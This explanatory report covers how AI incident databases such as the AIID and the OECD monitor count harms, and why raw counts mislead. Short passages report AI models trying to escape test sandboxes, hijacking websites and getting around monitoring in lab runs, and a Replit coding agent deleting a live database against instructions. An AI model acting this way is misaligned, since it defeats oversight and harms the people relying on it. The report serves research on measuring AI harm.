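# Tracking AI incidents when failures are too common to list

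## What is an AI incident, and who records them?

An AI incident is an event in which an AI system contributes to harm or nearly does. Examples include a robotaxi driving into a flooded road, a legal research tool inventing a quotation that ends up in a court filing, and a scammer cloning a daughter's voice to phone her mother. Several organisations keep public lists of such events, which they compile mostly from news articles. Researchers, journalists and officials use these lists to learn what goes wrong with AI and, increasingly, whether it is going wrong more often.

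Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that general-purpose AI has reached billions of users and that public databases catch only a fraction of the harm. These databases may grow because AI systems have become more dangerous, because more people use AI, or because more people are watching for failures.

Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, began the AI Incident Database (AIID) as a spreadsheet in late 2018. Its original purpose was to help companies learn from past AI failures, not to measure danger. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, writes that aviation and nuclear power systematically collected their failures and learned from them, while AI had no collective memory, so companies kept repeating the same mistakes. In *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*, a talk at a workshop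 of the US standards agency NIST, McGregor (2026) explained why "incidents" was chosen over other candidates for the name. "Accidents" and "failures" leave out intentional harm, "hazards" and "vulnerabilities" do not describe events, and "crashes" and "recalls" are too specific.

An engineer needs one good account of each kind of failure to prevent a repeat. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, later built a monitor that it hoped would also provide real-time evidence for policy, especially on which risks are real and which types of system cause them. Policy questions soon become questions about how often failures happen, which a collection of good accounts cannot answer.

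### Incident, hazard, near miss and report

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reports that there was no consensus definition of an AI incident as of July 2025. Laws that require companies to report incidents have their own, usually narrower, definitions of a "serious" incident. Two working definitions matter most for the public lists.

The AIID's definition is the looser one. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an event in which an AI system played an important role and people, property or the environment allegedly suffered harm or nearly did. The definition says "allegedly" because the editors record what public sources claim and do not rule on whether it is true. To decide whether the AI's role was important enough, they ask whether the same harm would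 probably have happened in much the same way without it. A leak of employee data through ordinary lax access controls fails that test, even if the company had gathered the data to train an AI. Minor harm can qualify, such as a court filing that lawyers later had to correct, but an outage that only annoyed users does not.

Incident 1695 is a typical recent entry. An AI medical scribe, software that listens to a consultation and writes the notes, reportedly added a false claim of psychedelic-mushroom use to an Australian patient's record.

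The OECD's definition requires harm to have occurred. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, call an event or series of events an AI incident if the development, use or malfunction of an AI system leads to harm, directly or indirectly. They list the harms that count:

- injury or damage to health, including mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
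- harm to property, communities or the environment

A *hazard* is a danger that could plausibly lead to one of these harms but has not yet done so. In November 2026 Estonia's justice and digital ministry assessed 14 AI tools and told the public to stop using three of them, including the Chinese models DeepSeek and Qwen, because of data-security risks. Nobody had reported a breach, so the OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* lists the warning as a hazard. The AIID calls much the same thing an "issue". Its editors expect "hazard" to prevail, and *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024) announced plans to harmonise the two terms.

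A *near miss* falls between the two. The system helps start events that would easily have caused harm, but something outside the system stops them. If a robot starts moving dangerously and a worker cuts the power, Atherton and McGregor count it as a near miss. If the robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, they usually do not, because a built-in safeguard worked. Paeth and colleagues give the AIID's Incident 8 as an example, in which Uber's self-driving cars ran red lights and only the surrounding circumstances prevented harm.

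The two organisations classify that case differently. The AIID counts a near miss as an incident, whereas Perset and Aranda place near misses under hazards. The AIID's total and the OECD's total for incidents alone therefore cover different things. From here on, this report uses "incident" in the AIID's wider sense.

A *report* is one document about an incident. The Australian broadcaster ABC's article about the medical scribe is a report, and the error in the patient's record is the incident. One incident can gather many reports. If a local newspaper describes a robotaxi blocking an ambulance and a regulator later opens an investigation, the regulator's notice joins the existing entry and does not start a new one. (Repeated failures of the same system fall under a separate AIID rule.)

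### How the lists are made

Anyone can submit a document to the AIID. A human editor then checks whether it describes a specific event, searches for an existing entry, and either attaches the document to that entry or creates a new one. According to Mengesha and colleagues, the database had received 5,866 submissions by spring 2026. Of these, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, and the rest were anonymous. Most contributors send in articles they happen to read about something that went wrong, rather than searching for incidents.

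A few people actively search for incidents, and one of them heavily shapes the collection. The AI Incident Database's *About* page credits its lead editor, Daniel Atherton, with 902 new incidents and 3,336 reports, well over half of all submissions. What Atherton searches for in a given month affects the data. Between May and July 2026, the database issued 148 new incident identifiers, and at least 15 of them concern Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton (2026) explains in *AI Incident Roundup* that AI-made videos around an election there prompted a closer look at the local press, and then a search back through older coverage. Atherton warns readers not to take such clusters as a measure of how often harm occurred. Concentrated searches of Balkan news sources also contributed to the 109 identifiers added in the previous three months, as the AI Incident Database (2026)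 noted at the time.

The AI Incident Database probably held somewhat fewer than 1,697 incidents in September 2026. Its front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, showed an Incident 1697 that month, but editors merge duplicate entries for the same event and retire a number, so the identifiers run higher than the number of incidents. The latest actual count comes from Mengesha and colleagues, who found 1,460 incidents in spring 2026. The identifiers had reached 1470 at the end of April, so the gap was probably small then. McGregor put the number of reports at 6,173 in mid-May, a little over four for each incident.

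The OECD's monitor relies on software from start to finish. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* sets out the process as it stood in September 2025:

1. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those covering the same happening. The monitor takes the groups that concern AI, about 1,000 a day.
2. A small language model discards groups that seem unrelated to harm or danger. A larger one sorts the remainder into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
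3. The models classify each article separately, and the most common label among a group's articles becomes the label of the whole group.
4. Another model writes a title and summary and fills in details such as the country and the type of harm.
5. The software compares the new summary with the ten most similar ones already on the list, and a model judges whether they describe the same event.

The software gathers articles for four days after an event. The OECD acknowledges that later coverage is likely to enter the list as a separate event. Coverage of a lawsuit or an inquiry often comes months later.

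This method produces far more entries. Mengesha and colleagues found 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards in spring 2026. The OECD showed about 17,048 entries of both kinds in mid-September and about 19,438 by 27 November, an increase of roughly 33 a day. The AIID added between one and two a day over the summer. These rates can't be used to compare how much harm each database finds, because the two count different things. The OECD's hazards for late November include a bank's forecast of job losses and a speech by the Pope on military AI, whereas under the AIID's guide, editors should keep forecasts without an event out of the incident list. A single entry can also cover many events; one from 27 November covers more than 1,000 data breaches in South Korea.

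A third collection, the AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Incidents and Controversies) repository, has a broader scope. Its name covers automated systems that few people would call AI, and disputes as well as harms. According to Paeth and colleagues, it draws on public reports similar to the AIID's but handles them differently.

The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify incidents from the AIID's reports rather than gathering its own. The model classifies each incident by type of risk, cause, severity of harm and the risk level it would have under the EU's AI Act. The AI Incident Database explained in April 2025 that the software stores a short justification with every decision so that people can trace its mistakes. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a small test in which two human reviewers separately classified the same ten incidents and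 then settled their differences. After the team reworded one set of instructions, the best model matched the settled answers at least as well as the two reviewers had matched each other.

That is encouraging, but on severity the standard for comparison was weak, because the reviewers' agreement scored only 0.31 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The team had also tuned the instructions on the same ten incidents. Even a perfect classifier could only sort what people had submitted. About half of the tracker's incidents are intentional, and the most common purpose of the systems involved is making deepfake videos. Both findings describe only the AIID's contents, which MIT says are subject to sampling bias.

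### Exposure, rate and reporting probability

Mengesha and colleagues name three things that a raw count mixes together: how much people use AI, how often a given amount of use causes harm, and how likely anyone is to report the harm. Multiplied together, they give the number of incidents that a list can expect to receive:

**expected reported incidents = exposure × rate × reporting probability**

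*Exposure* is the amount of use in which harm could occur. The natural unit depends on the system: conversations for a chatbot, miles for a robotaxi, or runs for an AI agent that carries out tasks by itself. The *rate* is the number of harmful events divided by exposure, and its usual level is the *base rate*. For AI medical scribes, exposure might be the number of appointments they transcribe, and the rate would be the share of those appointments in which the scribe writes something harmful into the record. *Reporting probability* is the chance that somebody notices a harmful event and records it.

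Suppose people use a system 10 million times one year and 40 million times the next, while the system becomes safer and incident reporting becomes patchier.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 10 million uses | 40 million uses | × 4 |
| Rate | 1 harm per 100,000 uses | 1 harm per 200,000 uses | × 1/2 |
| Total harms | 100 | 200 | × 2 |
| Reporting probability | 20% | 5% | × 1/4 |
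| Reported incidents | 20 | 10 | × 1/2 |

Reported incidents halve while the number of people harmed doubles. Harm per use also halves, but it matches the fall in reported incidents only because the fourfold growth in use happens to cancel the fourfold drop in reporting. Had reporting stayed at 20%, the same safer system would have produced 40 reported incidents, twice as many as in the first year. Someone who sees only the bottom row can't work out use, harm per use or the reporting rate from that one number. The formula also gives only an average, so with 10 reported incidents expected, a year with 7 or 13 would be unremarkable.

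Reporting can fall from 20% to 5% without a large change at any one stage, because an event has to get through several stages before it reaches a list. Mengesha and colleagues describe six. Someone must be able to detect the harm, recognise AI as the cause, make a record that survives, and get that record to a person who will report it. The database must then pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition. If three quarters of events get through each stage, about 18% reach the list. If three fifths get through, fewer than 5% do. Some kinds of event are also more likely to be lost than others. A shocking chatbot reply in English that goes viral has a good chance of reaching the list, while a credit-scoring model that quietly penalises certain postcodes in a country where English is not the main language has very little.

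Booth (2026) used AIID figures to report in *TIME* that AI incidents rose 50% year over year from 2022 to 2024, and that incidents in the first ten months of 2025 had already exceeded the 2024 total. A 50% rise would occur if use grew by half and nothing else changed, but also if use tripled while the systems became twice as safe.

The OECD's monitor offers a partial correction by showing incidents and hazards as a percentage of all AI news events as well as a count. That percentage has been falling. But it also depends on how much other AI news there is, so more coverage of product launches would lower it even if AI did as much harm as before.

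## When does a list of incidents stop being informative?

A list of incidents works well while failures are rare enough for someone to notice each one, write about it and file it as a separate case. As failures become common, editors run out of time, journalists lose interest in events that are no longer new, and one entry may stand for a single victim or for thousands. The length of the list then becomes a less reliable measure of the amount of harm, which it may overstate or understate.

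### Editors run out of time

Each submission to the AIID takes an editor a fair amount of work. Atherton and McGregor ask editors to look for an existing entry, save the full text of the source, settle on a date, write a title and a short description, and tag everyone involved. They say coverage depends on "editor capacity", as well as on language, press freedom and institutions' willingness to disclose failures.

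Lists compiled by software grow much longer than those compiled by hand. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,331 incidents involving children, with 1,143 from the OECD monitor, 141 from the AIAAIC repository and 47 from the AIID. Editors' limited time can't explain the whole gap, because the lists also differ in scope. The team removed duplicates too, so an event that appeared in several lists may have counted towards only one. Still, the 24-to-1 ratio between the OECD monitor and the AIID suggests that editors working by hand record a small part of what the press publishes.

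People can carefully review a few hundred cases by hand. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) describes a catalogue of failures and demonstrated weaknesses in AI agents. The catalogue began with 602 candidates. One curator reviewed every suspected duplicate, and merging the duplicates left 487 records. A second person then checked all of them.

Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an article for the news site Axios, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes in which AI models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. These steps included escaping from sandboxes (closed-off test environments), hijacking websites and trying to get around monitoring. Reviewing 20,000 episodes at half an hour each would take an editor 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work.

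A low rate of misbehaviour can produce a total that large. According to Mills, Anthropic and other companies conduct hundreds of thousands of test runs or more. In one set of tests, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 tried to escape its sandbox in 1.5% of runs. At that rate, 200,000 runs would produce 3,000 attempts, and a million runs would produce 15,000. A company that doubled its testing would get twice as many episodes from the same model.

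The 1.5% doesn't apply to testing in general, though, because Anthropic designed those experiments so that the model could solve the task only by escaping. Some of the other episodes also came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. The total includes failed attempts, and most episodes are not known to have harmed anyone outside the companies. Some did have outside effects, such as when OpenAI's agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users.

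Even with unlimited time, the AIID's editors would leave out many of these episodes, since their guide normally excludes model errors that stay inside testing. They also can't see most of the episodes, because they work from public documents and have to wait for somebody to publish, while a company can scan its own transcripts by machine.

### Novelty wears off

Mengesha and colleagues include novelty and drama among the qualities that make an incident likely to reach a public database. They also describe how coverage shifts over time from first reports of an event to analysis and trend stories. An article on deepfake nudes in schools might draw on dozens of cases without identifying any of them well enough for an editor to create an entry. The press could then publish more about a problem while the list grew more slowly.

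Journalists seem to have paid less attention to invented citations in court filings as cases became more common. In April 2025, Damien Charlotin, who teaches legal data analysis in Paris, began a database of court decisions in cases where AI had produced fake citations or other invented material. Robert (2026) reports in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* that the database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026. Charlotin gave four or five interviews a week for the first six months. Requests have since eased, even though about 60% of the cases come from 2026. Interviews about a database are only a rough guide to how often journalists cover individual cases.

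Charlotin's list can survive a loss of press interest better than a news-based one, because he finds cases through referrals, targeted searches and automated extraction. His quarterly count has nevertheless been falling:

| Quarter of 2026 | Cases |
|---|---|
| First | 462 |
| Second | 435 |
| Third | 376 |
| Fourth, to 23 November | 117 |

At the same pace, the fourth quarter would end with about 200 decisions, although Charlotin may yet find more from that quarter. He mostly credits better AI models and tools for the decline, which is plausible. But *AI Hallucination Cases* also explains that the database doesn't cover all fake citations. The count would fall in much the same way if judges came to regard fake citations as too ordinary to mention in their decisions.

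Lee (2026), in *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, recalls knowing of only two or three British hallucination cases in February 2025 and expecting better technology to make the problem insignificant. By October 2026 Lee's list had 100 entries, and Lee still considers the problem significant. Charlotin, whose list has more than 20 times as many cases, thinks hallucinations are not a major problem. Neither list can settle the disagreement, because neither counts all the filings that people prepared with AI.

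The missing number also limits comparisons within a list. People who represent themselves, including lawyers who do so, account for 64% of Lee's entries, and other lawyers or law-firm teams for 18%. Lee warns that these figures don't establish which group makes more errors. The total also includes suspected and disputed cases, and an entry isn't necessarily a unique judgment.

*AI Hacking Incidents* (2026) lists 289 reported cyberattacks in which attackers used AI or credibly may have done so. For 201 of them, only one independent publisher had covered the attack. Most of those 201 would probably be missing from the list if the one publisher that covered each had chosen another story. The count rose from 80 in 2025 to 177 in the first ten and a half months of 2026, but according to the site, its figures reflect what people noticed and wrote up.

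### What one entry stands for

Between November 2025 and January 2026, the AIID added two scams of very different sizes, counting each as one incident. In Incident 1256, deepfake investment adverts reportedly defrauded 5,000 Swedes of 500 million kronor. In Incident 1276, an Ottawa couple reportedly lost C$177,023 to a fake Elon Musk.

Mengesha and colleagues encountered this problem when they studied chatbots that encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations with US users. A language model found two matching AIID entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025, a sixfold increase. It also estimated how many harms those entries represented, and that total rose at least 5,000-fold, from two to between 10,014 and 110,025. Nearly all of the increase in estimated harms came from two 2025 entries, one based on an OpenAI statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thinking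 and the other on an assessment of harmful chatbot personas across several platforms. Neither growth figure measures how much more often chatbots gave dangerous replies.

Under the AIID's October 2026 guide, a separate event should normally involve the same system as a known incident, and have substantially similar causes and harms, to count as a *variant* of it. Editors can attach a variant to the known incident instead of creating a new one, so if a product fails in the same way a hundred more times, the total may not change. They can still create a new incident if combining the events would hide something important, such as a different institution's response.

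Atherton and McGregor advise against calling an event a variant of an earlier incident if nobody knows which system was involved. Victims of a deepfake scam seldom learn which tool made the video, so repeated scams tend to be listed as separate incidents. As a result, they raise the total more readily than repeated faults in a known product do. Five entries from the same three months concern scams or false promotions that use Musk's likeness.

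Editors can record a coordinated campaign as one incident if the source presents it as a single operation with the same actors, tools, targets and objective. Separate incidents are usually preferable if sources document victims, dates or countries independently. Editors may also create entries for both the campaign and one of its events, and can use the same news report to support both. But under the guide, they should not create a separate record for every post, image, transaction or target. Editors record a study that reports a pattern without identifying particular events as an issue, the AIID's term for a hazard, which does not add to the incident count.

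Suppose that deepfake adverts defraud 5,000 people. The number of new incidents depends on how the fraud is organised and what sources document:

| What the sources describe | Likely treatment | New incidents |
|---|---|---|
| One gang's operation, with 5,000 victims | One campaign | 1 |
| The same operation, plus a detailed account of one victim's case | A campaign and a constituent event | 2 |
| Unconnected scams, with 12 victims' cases documented separately | Separate incidents | 12 |
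| A survey estimating 5,000 victims but identifying no cases | An issue | 0 |

The survey would be the best evidence of the scale of the fraud, but it is the only source in the table that leaves the incident count unchanged. These rules make sense for a collection of cases, since 5,000 near-identical entries would make the other cases hard to find. They also mean that the count can change because journalists describe a fraud differently, even if the fraud itself stays the same.

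The OECD monitor has the opposite problem, because its software often creates several entries for one event. Mengesha and colleagues found many duplicates, as well as composite stories that discuss a general pattern or combine several cases. A similar search for chatbots and self-harm returned eight entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After the team removed composite stories and duplicates, one individual case remained for 2024 and three for 2025, which is too few to establish a trend despite the nearly tenfold rise in entries. Many of the discarded entries covered chatbots' general tendency to give bad answers or lawsuits over events already on the list.

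### How a blog post became a study

On 2 February 2026 the AIID published one of its regular summaries of new entries. Atherton titled the section on impersonation scams "Deepfake-enabled fraud is now a default business model". Four days later the *Guardian* ran an article headlined "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds".

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents the episode as a sign that the public wants statements of this kind, and that whoever makes them has a responsibility to get them right. The criticism comes partly from inside the AIID, since its founder, Sean McGregor, is a co-author.

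The summary was based on 108 new incident identifiers. About a quarter of the titles concern impersonation scams, which Atherton described as the largest and most repetitive group in the batch. Some events were old, including the Ottawa couple's loss in 2023 and a political deepfake from 2020. The batch was good evidence that scammers in many countries were using the same method, but it included no estimate of how many people had encountered or fallen for such scams, and no earlier figure for comparison.

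Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and data from the companies that run the systems to track harms that have become common across a population. They recommend the same for harms too private or diffuse for people to report one by one, such as dangerous conversations with chatbots.

### What lists are still good for

Engineers can still learn from single cases. In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database during a freeze on changes, despite repeated instructions to leave it alone. No attacker was involved. The Agent Incident Registry contains 92 failures without an attacker, and 87 of them had real consequences for someone.

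Kumar and colleagues compared their records with InjecAgent, a well-known set of 1,054 security tests for AI agents. Every InjecAgent test hides an attacker's instruction in material that the agent reads, so a developer who relied on it alone would never test for a failure like Replit's. Finding that gap required examples of failures without an attacker, and no knowledge of how often they happen. (The team's employer sells security products for AI agents, a conflict of interest that the paper discloses.)

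Lists can also catch the first case of a kind. In November 2025 the AIID recorded that a Chinese state-linked group had reportedly used Anthropic's Claude Code for autonomous cyber espionage, and Anthropic called it the first reported AI-orchestrated campaign of this kind. Defenders had reason to act on that one case without waiting to learn how common such attacks were. The method Mengesha and colleagues propose for estimating trends can't replace lists for this purpose, because an analyst has to define a harm before measuring it. They acknowledge that it won't identify new ways AI causes harm.

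A third use is preserving evidence. The AIID keeps the text of its sources, and Atherton and McGregor forbid editors to paraphrase or "improve" it. If a publisher later deletes or alters an article, researchers can still check the original allegations. The Agent Incident Registry requires a working source and an exact quotation for every record, and at the time of the paper it had set aside 52 leads that lacked them.

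A list of incidents doesn't measure how often they happen. Kumar and colleagues write that "no count in this paper estimates incidence, prevalence, vendor risk, or control efficacy". Percentages within their registry also depend heavily on who publishes. Among the 336 records in which a generative AI agent itself took the action, 24% involved real harm. The figure would be 40% without the ten websites that supplied the most records, because some prolific publishers mainly report weaknesses that researchers demonstrated before anyone was hurt.

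## Do published incident counts follow the real frequency of harm?

A list that misses most incidents could still show trends. If the AIID recorded one in twelve harmful events every year, its count would be far too low but would rise and fall with the real number. To check whether a list does this, researchers need a fuller count of the same kind of event. California comes close to providing one for self-driving cars, because it requires companies that test them to report collisions.

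In April 2026 Abraham and colleagues compared the AIID's self-driving incidents with those official reports and found little agreement between the two records on when things got better or worse. This is good evidence against using monthly AIID counts to measure self-driving safety, but much weaker evidence about incident counts in general, because the two records cover different events and the AIID has few self-driving incidents.

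### The two records

The AIID series consisted of 75 incidents and 565 reports from July 2014 to February 2025. The series had no incidents in 57% of the months and never more than four in a month.

The official series came from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV). Under the rules of that period, a company testing self-driving cars on public roads had ten days to report any collision that caused property damage, injury or death, so the series includes minor collisions whether or not journalists covered them. The California DMV (2026) had received 915 reports by 9 January 2026. Companies also had to report their test miles, which measure exposure.

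Abraham and colleagues processed the data in three main ways:

- **Delay correction.** AIID reports appeared an average of 170 days after the event, so recent months always look quieter than they were. The team estimated how many reports were still to come and raised the counts for the last six months to match. This allows for late reports, but not for events that nobody ever reports.
- **Exposure.** For December 2020 to November 2024, the team divided incidents by the number of miles that cars drove autonomously in California.
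- **Change points.** An algorithm called PELT split each series into stretches with different averages. Every extra split had to improve the fit by more than a fixed penalty, which kept the algorithm from treating each bump as a new era.

### Six phases of an incident type

The team also sorted the months into phases, an idea it took from public health. During the COVID-19 pandemic, health agencies had incomplete case counts but still had to decide what to do. They declared phases, such as acceleration or decline, and matched their measures to them. Abraham and colleagues propose six phases for a type of AI incident:

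| Phase | Meaning |
|---|---|
| No evidenced occurrence | Nobody has recorded an incident, perhaps because nobody could detect one |
| Rare occurrence | Incidents are sporadic and the rate is very low |
| Rapid expansion and unmitigated | Incidents grow faster than use, and effective controls are not yet in place |
| Endemic and unmitigated | The rate has settled at a persistently high level |
| Endemic and mitigated | Incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe |
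| Rare and mitigated | Incidents are infrequent and mild, and controls work well |

An incident type can also return to an earlier phase, for instance if a safeguard stops working. The team suggests that the first two phases may need only passive monitoring, while rapid expansion or an unmitigated endemic phase needs immediate investigation.

For the comparison, the team assigned phases with a formula based on how far a month's count stood above or below the average and whether counts had been rising over three months. The formula is cruder than the definitions because it labels even a single month without incidents "no evidenced occurrence", even if cars have been crashing for years. The definitions also refer to rates, but the team had no mileage data for much of the AIID series and had to use raw counts there.

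### What the comparison found

The correlation between monthly AIID incidents and monthly official collisions was 0.123, where 1 would mean that the two series rise and fall in perfect proportion and 0 would mean that they have no such relationship. Because news coverage takes time, the analysis also shifted the series against each other by up to six months either way. The highest correlation was 0.199, with the AIID running two months behind, and even that was not statistically significant.

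The phases matched in 15.3% of the 85 months the team compared, against 9.7% expected by chance. The resulting Cohen's kappa is 0.062, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

PELT found five change points in the official series: April 2020, February 2021, December 2021, August 2023 and November 2024. It found only two of these in the AIID series, February 2021 and November 2024, plus one in October 2022 that was not in the official series.

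The AIID and official collision records diverged after the robotaxi company Cruise suspended operations in October 2023, the month one of its cars reportedly struck a pedestrian and dragged the person about 20 feet. Cruise's collisions in the official records fell from between six and eight a month to almost none. In the AIID, average incident levels across all companies were slightly higher in the six months after the suspension than in the six months before. That rise was well within the range of chance, but the AIID counts alone gave no sign that a large fleet had left the road.

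The mileage data are weak evidence that autonomous driving became safer. The AIID has 39 incidents for the four years with mileage data. Companies reported 23.4 million autonomous miles in those years, which gives a rate of 1.67 incidents per million miles. The raw count was nearly flat, while the rate fell by 0.023 incidents per million miles each month. If the true rate had not changed, a slope at least this steep would still appear about 27% of the time (p = 0.274). Abraham and colleagues interpret the difference between the two trends as a sign that growing use, rather than growing danger, drives the incident count. That may be right, but these figures can't establish it. Mengesha and colleagues, using denser federal crash reports, estimated a clearer fall, from 9.4 to 5.4 incidents per million miles between 2024 and 2025.

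### How much the mismatch proves

The two series would have differed even if the AIID's editors had missed nothing. The DMV's record covers only California, while the AIID's series includes events in other states and events that no collision register would contain. When Abraham and colleagues separately weighted the incidents by severity, two of the three they rated most severe were not crashes. One involved the navigation app Waze during a wildfire, and the other was a set of allegations that Tesla had misrepresented its driver-assistance features.

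The official record consists mostly of minor collisions. *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences* (2021) analysed 168 California collisions from 2014 to 2019 in which the car had been driving itself. Rear-end collisions made up 62% and sideswipes 21%. In 35% of cases, the self-driving car had been yielding to another road user beforehand. If a human driver runs into the back of a waiting robotaxi, the official count includes the collision whatever the AI did, so the count is a poor measure of the harm that AI helped to cause, even though it measures collisions well.

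According to a California State Assembly analysis of a bill on self-driving cars, companies had to report collisions to the DMV for cars under a testing permit, but not for cars under a deployment permit, which allows commercial service. The mileage reports also covered only cars under a testing permit. The California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) reports that test miles fell from more than 9 million to about 4.5 million in the year to November 2024.

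Commercial driving was growing quickly at the time. Abdelhalim (2026), in *Millions of Trips, "Waymo" Empty Miles*, used data from a different state agency to count more than 86 million miles by Waymo's California robotaxis between August 2023 and December 2025. When a car moves from testing to commercial service, its miles drop out of the DMV's total, but journalists can still write about its crashes. That would make the AIID's rate per mile look too high towards the end of the study and hide part of any improvement.

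The small number of AIID incidents also limits how closely they can follow the official record. The DMV's public list shows about nine collisions a month from January 2019 to February 2025, roughly twelve times as many as the AIID records. A random one-in-twelve sample of those collisions would contain less than one a month, and luck would largely decide which months they fell in. Given how much the DMV's monthly totals vary, such a sample should have a correlation of only a little over 0.4 with the full record, so 0.4 is a fairer benchmark for the AIID than 1. The AIID's actual correlation of 0.123 is low enough that chance probably doesn't explain the whole difference, so it seems to do worse than a random sample would.

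Sparse data affected the phases even more. The AIID had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, so the formula labelled those months "no evidenced occurrence". The team gave that label to no month in the official record, so the two records could not agree in more than half of the comparison. In the other 39 months they agreed 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. This agreement is still poor, but the kappa is near zero partly because one quiet month can reset the formula.

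The length of the comparison is also puzzling. Abraham and colleagues say that the overlap ran from January 2019 to February 2025, which is 74 months, not 85. A period of 85 months starting in January 2019 would end in January 2026. The collision counts also suggest this later end date. The team analysed 793 official reports, and the DMV lists about 790 from January 2019 to early January 2026, but only about 670 up to February 2025. If the comparison did continue beyond the end of the AIID series, the last eleven months may have counted as months without incidents, which would have made the agreement look worse than it was.

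The monthly AIID count is still a poor measure of self-driving safety, because a count this sparse can't follow monthly changes, whatever the cause. But the result is limited evidence about other harms. News coverage might follow the real frequency better where events are more numerous, where almost every one is serious enough to report, or where researchers compare years instead of months.

### What a fairer test would look like

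A better test would match individual events instead of monthly totals. Researchers would search the AIID for every officially recorded collision and calculate the share they found, which is the reporting probability. If that share stayed steady from year to year, the AIID's count would be a usable, if noisy, guide to the trend.

The researchers would also need to make the two sets of crashes comparable. From the AIID, they would keep only California crashes in which an automated system was driving. In the official data, they would look separately at crashes that caused injuries, since journalists are more likely to cover those than crashes with only minor damage. They would add up incidents by quarter or year and compare the result with what a random sample of the same size could achieve.

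Better official data now exist for this test. Under the California DMV's *AV Reporting Requirements* (2026), companies have had to report collisions involving commercially deployed cars as well as test cars since 28 April 2026. They must also report the miles that deployed cars drive, and the first quarterly reports were due by the end of September. The test would still take a long time, because the AIID recorded only about ten self-driving incidents a year in the period with mileage data, and a drop from ten matched crashes to six could easily be luck.

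Self-driving cars would also be only one domain. Invented court citations would be a useful second one, because Charlotin's database is a much fuller count than news coverage, although it still depends on what judges write down.

### Should experts declare the phase?

Abraham and colleagues conclude from the mismatch that no formula should assign phases by itself. They want expert panels to declare the phases, much as health authorities do, with statistical models as an aid.

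To show that this could work, the researchers read the AIID's self-driving reports themselves and tried to reconstruct what had happened in California without the official data. They left out Tesla incidents because a human was supposed to be supervising the car, and used the locations in the reports to work out where companies had deployed their fleets. They also assumed that companies rarely make their cars more dangerous, so while the area of operation stays the same, the number of incidents depends mainly on miles driven.

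This reading produced three turning points. The first was a February 2016 collision between a Google self-driving car and a bus, which the team treats as the arrival of self-driving risk in California. The second was a June 2022 Cruise crash in San Francisco, which the team links to a faster expansion of robotaxis. The third was the October 2023 crash that led Cruise to suspend operations. The team says two of these correspond to the most important change points in the official series.

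Unlike PELT, the reading can explain events. A person who knows the industry will understand at once why Cruise's collisions stopped. But the reading is a weak test of expert panels. The "panel" was the team itself, which knew what had happened and had the official data for comparison. The dates match only loosely, since the nearest official change point to June 2022 is December 2021, and the nearest to October 2023 is August. The team also assumed that companies seldom make their cars more dangerous, which is part of what a monitoring system should find out. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that their reading identified changes in where and how much companies operated, not in risk per mile.

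A proper trial would give the same reports to several experts who had not seen the official figures. Each expert would date the turning points independently, and the researchers would compare the dates with the DMV's record and with each other. If the experts couldn't agree, a panel's declaration would depend mostly on who was on the panel.

McGregor, who worked on the study, presented a slide at the NIST workshop in May that described "nowcasting", or estimating the present state of AI harm from incomplete data, as possible but "super hard".

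### Deepfakes, where there is no official count

The team then applied its methods to deepfakes, for which no regulator records incidents or measures use. The data were 296 incidents and 1,114 reports from the AIID, covering March 2017 to September 2025.

The team used stars on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, as a stand-in for exposure. A star is roughly a bookmark. The team added up the stars of eight popular tools for making fake video or cloning voices, halving each star's weight every 24 months because old tools fall out of use. It measured public attention by Google searches for "deepfake". It then used a regression to estimate how many incidents each month should have had, given the stars, the searches and a general trend over time. The risk signal was the difference between that estimate and the actual number.

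PELT detected a lasting rise in the signal in March 2022. Over the next 43 months, the signal averaged 0.43 standard deviations above its long-run mean. The raw count surged only in 2023, so Abraham and colleagues argue that the underlying risk had shifted a year before the change appeared in the count.

There are good reasons to doubt that date. The team links the break to the release of two face-swapping tools, Roop and FaceFusion, but in its own list of tools it credits Roop with setting off a "2023 viral explosion". The team also reran the analysis with stars losing weight at different rates. Halving their weight every 6 or 12 months put the main break in February 2022. Halving it every 24 months, as in the main analysis, put the break in September 2021 rather than March 2022. Splitting the series into five stretches instead of three put the big jump in January 2023, when the raw count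 also surged. Deepfake incidents became more common relative to this measure of exposure in every version, but the timing varies, so the claim of a year's early warning is fragile.

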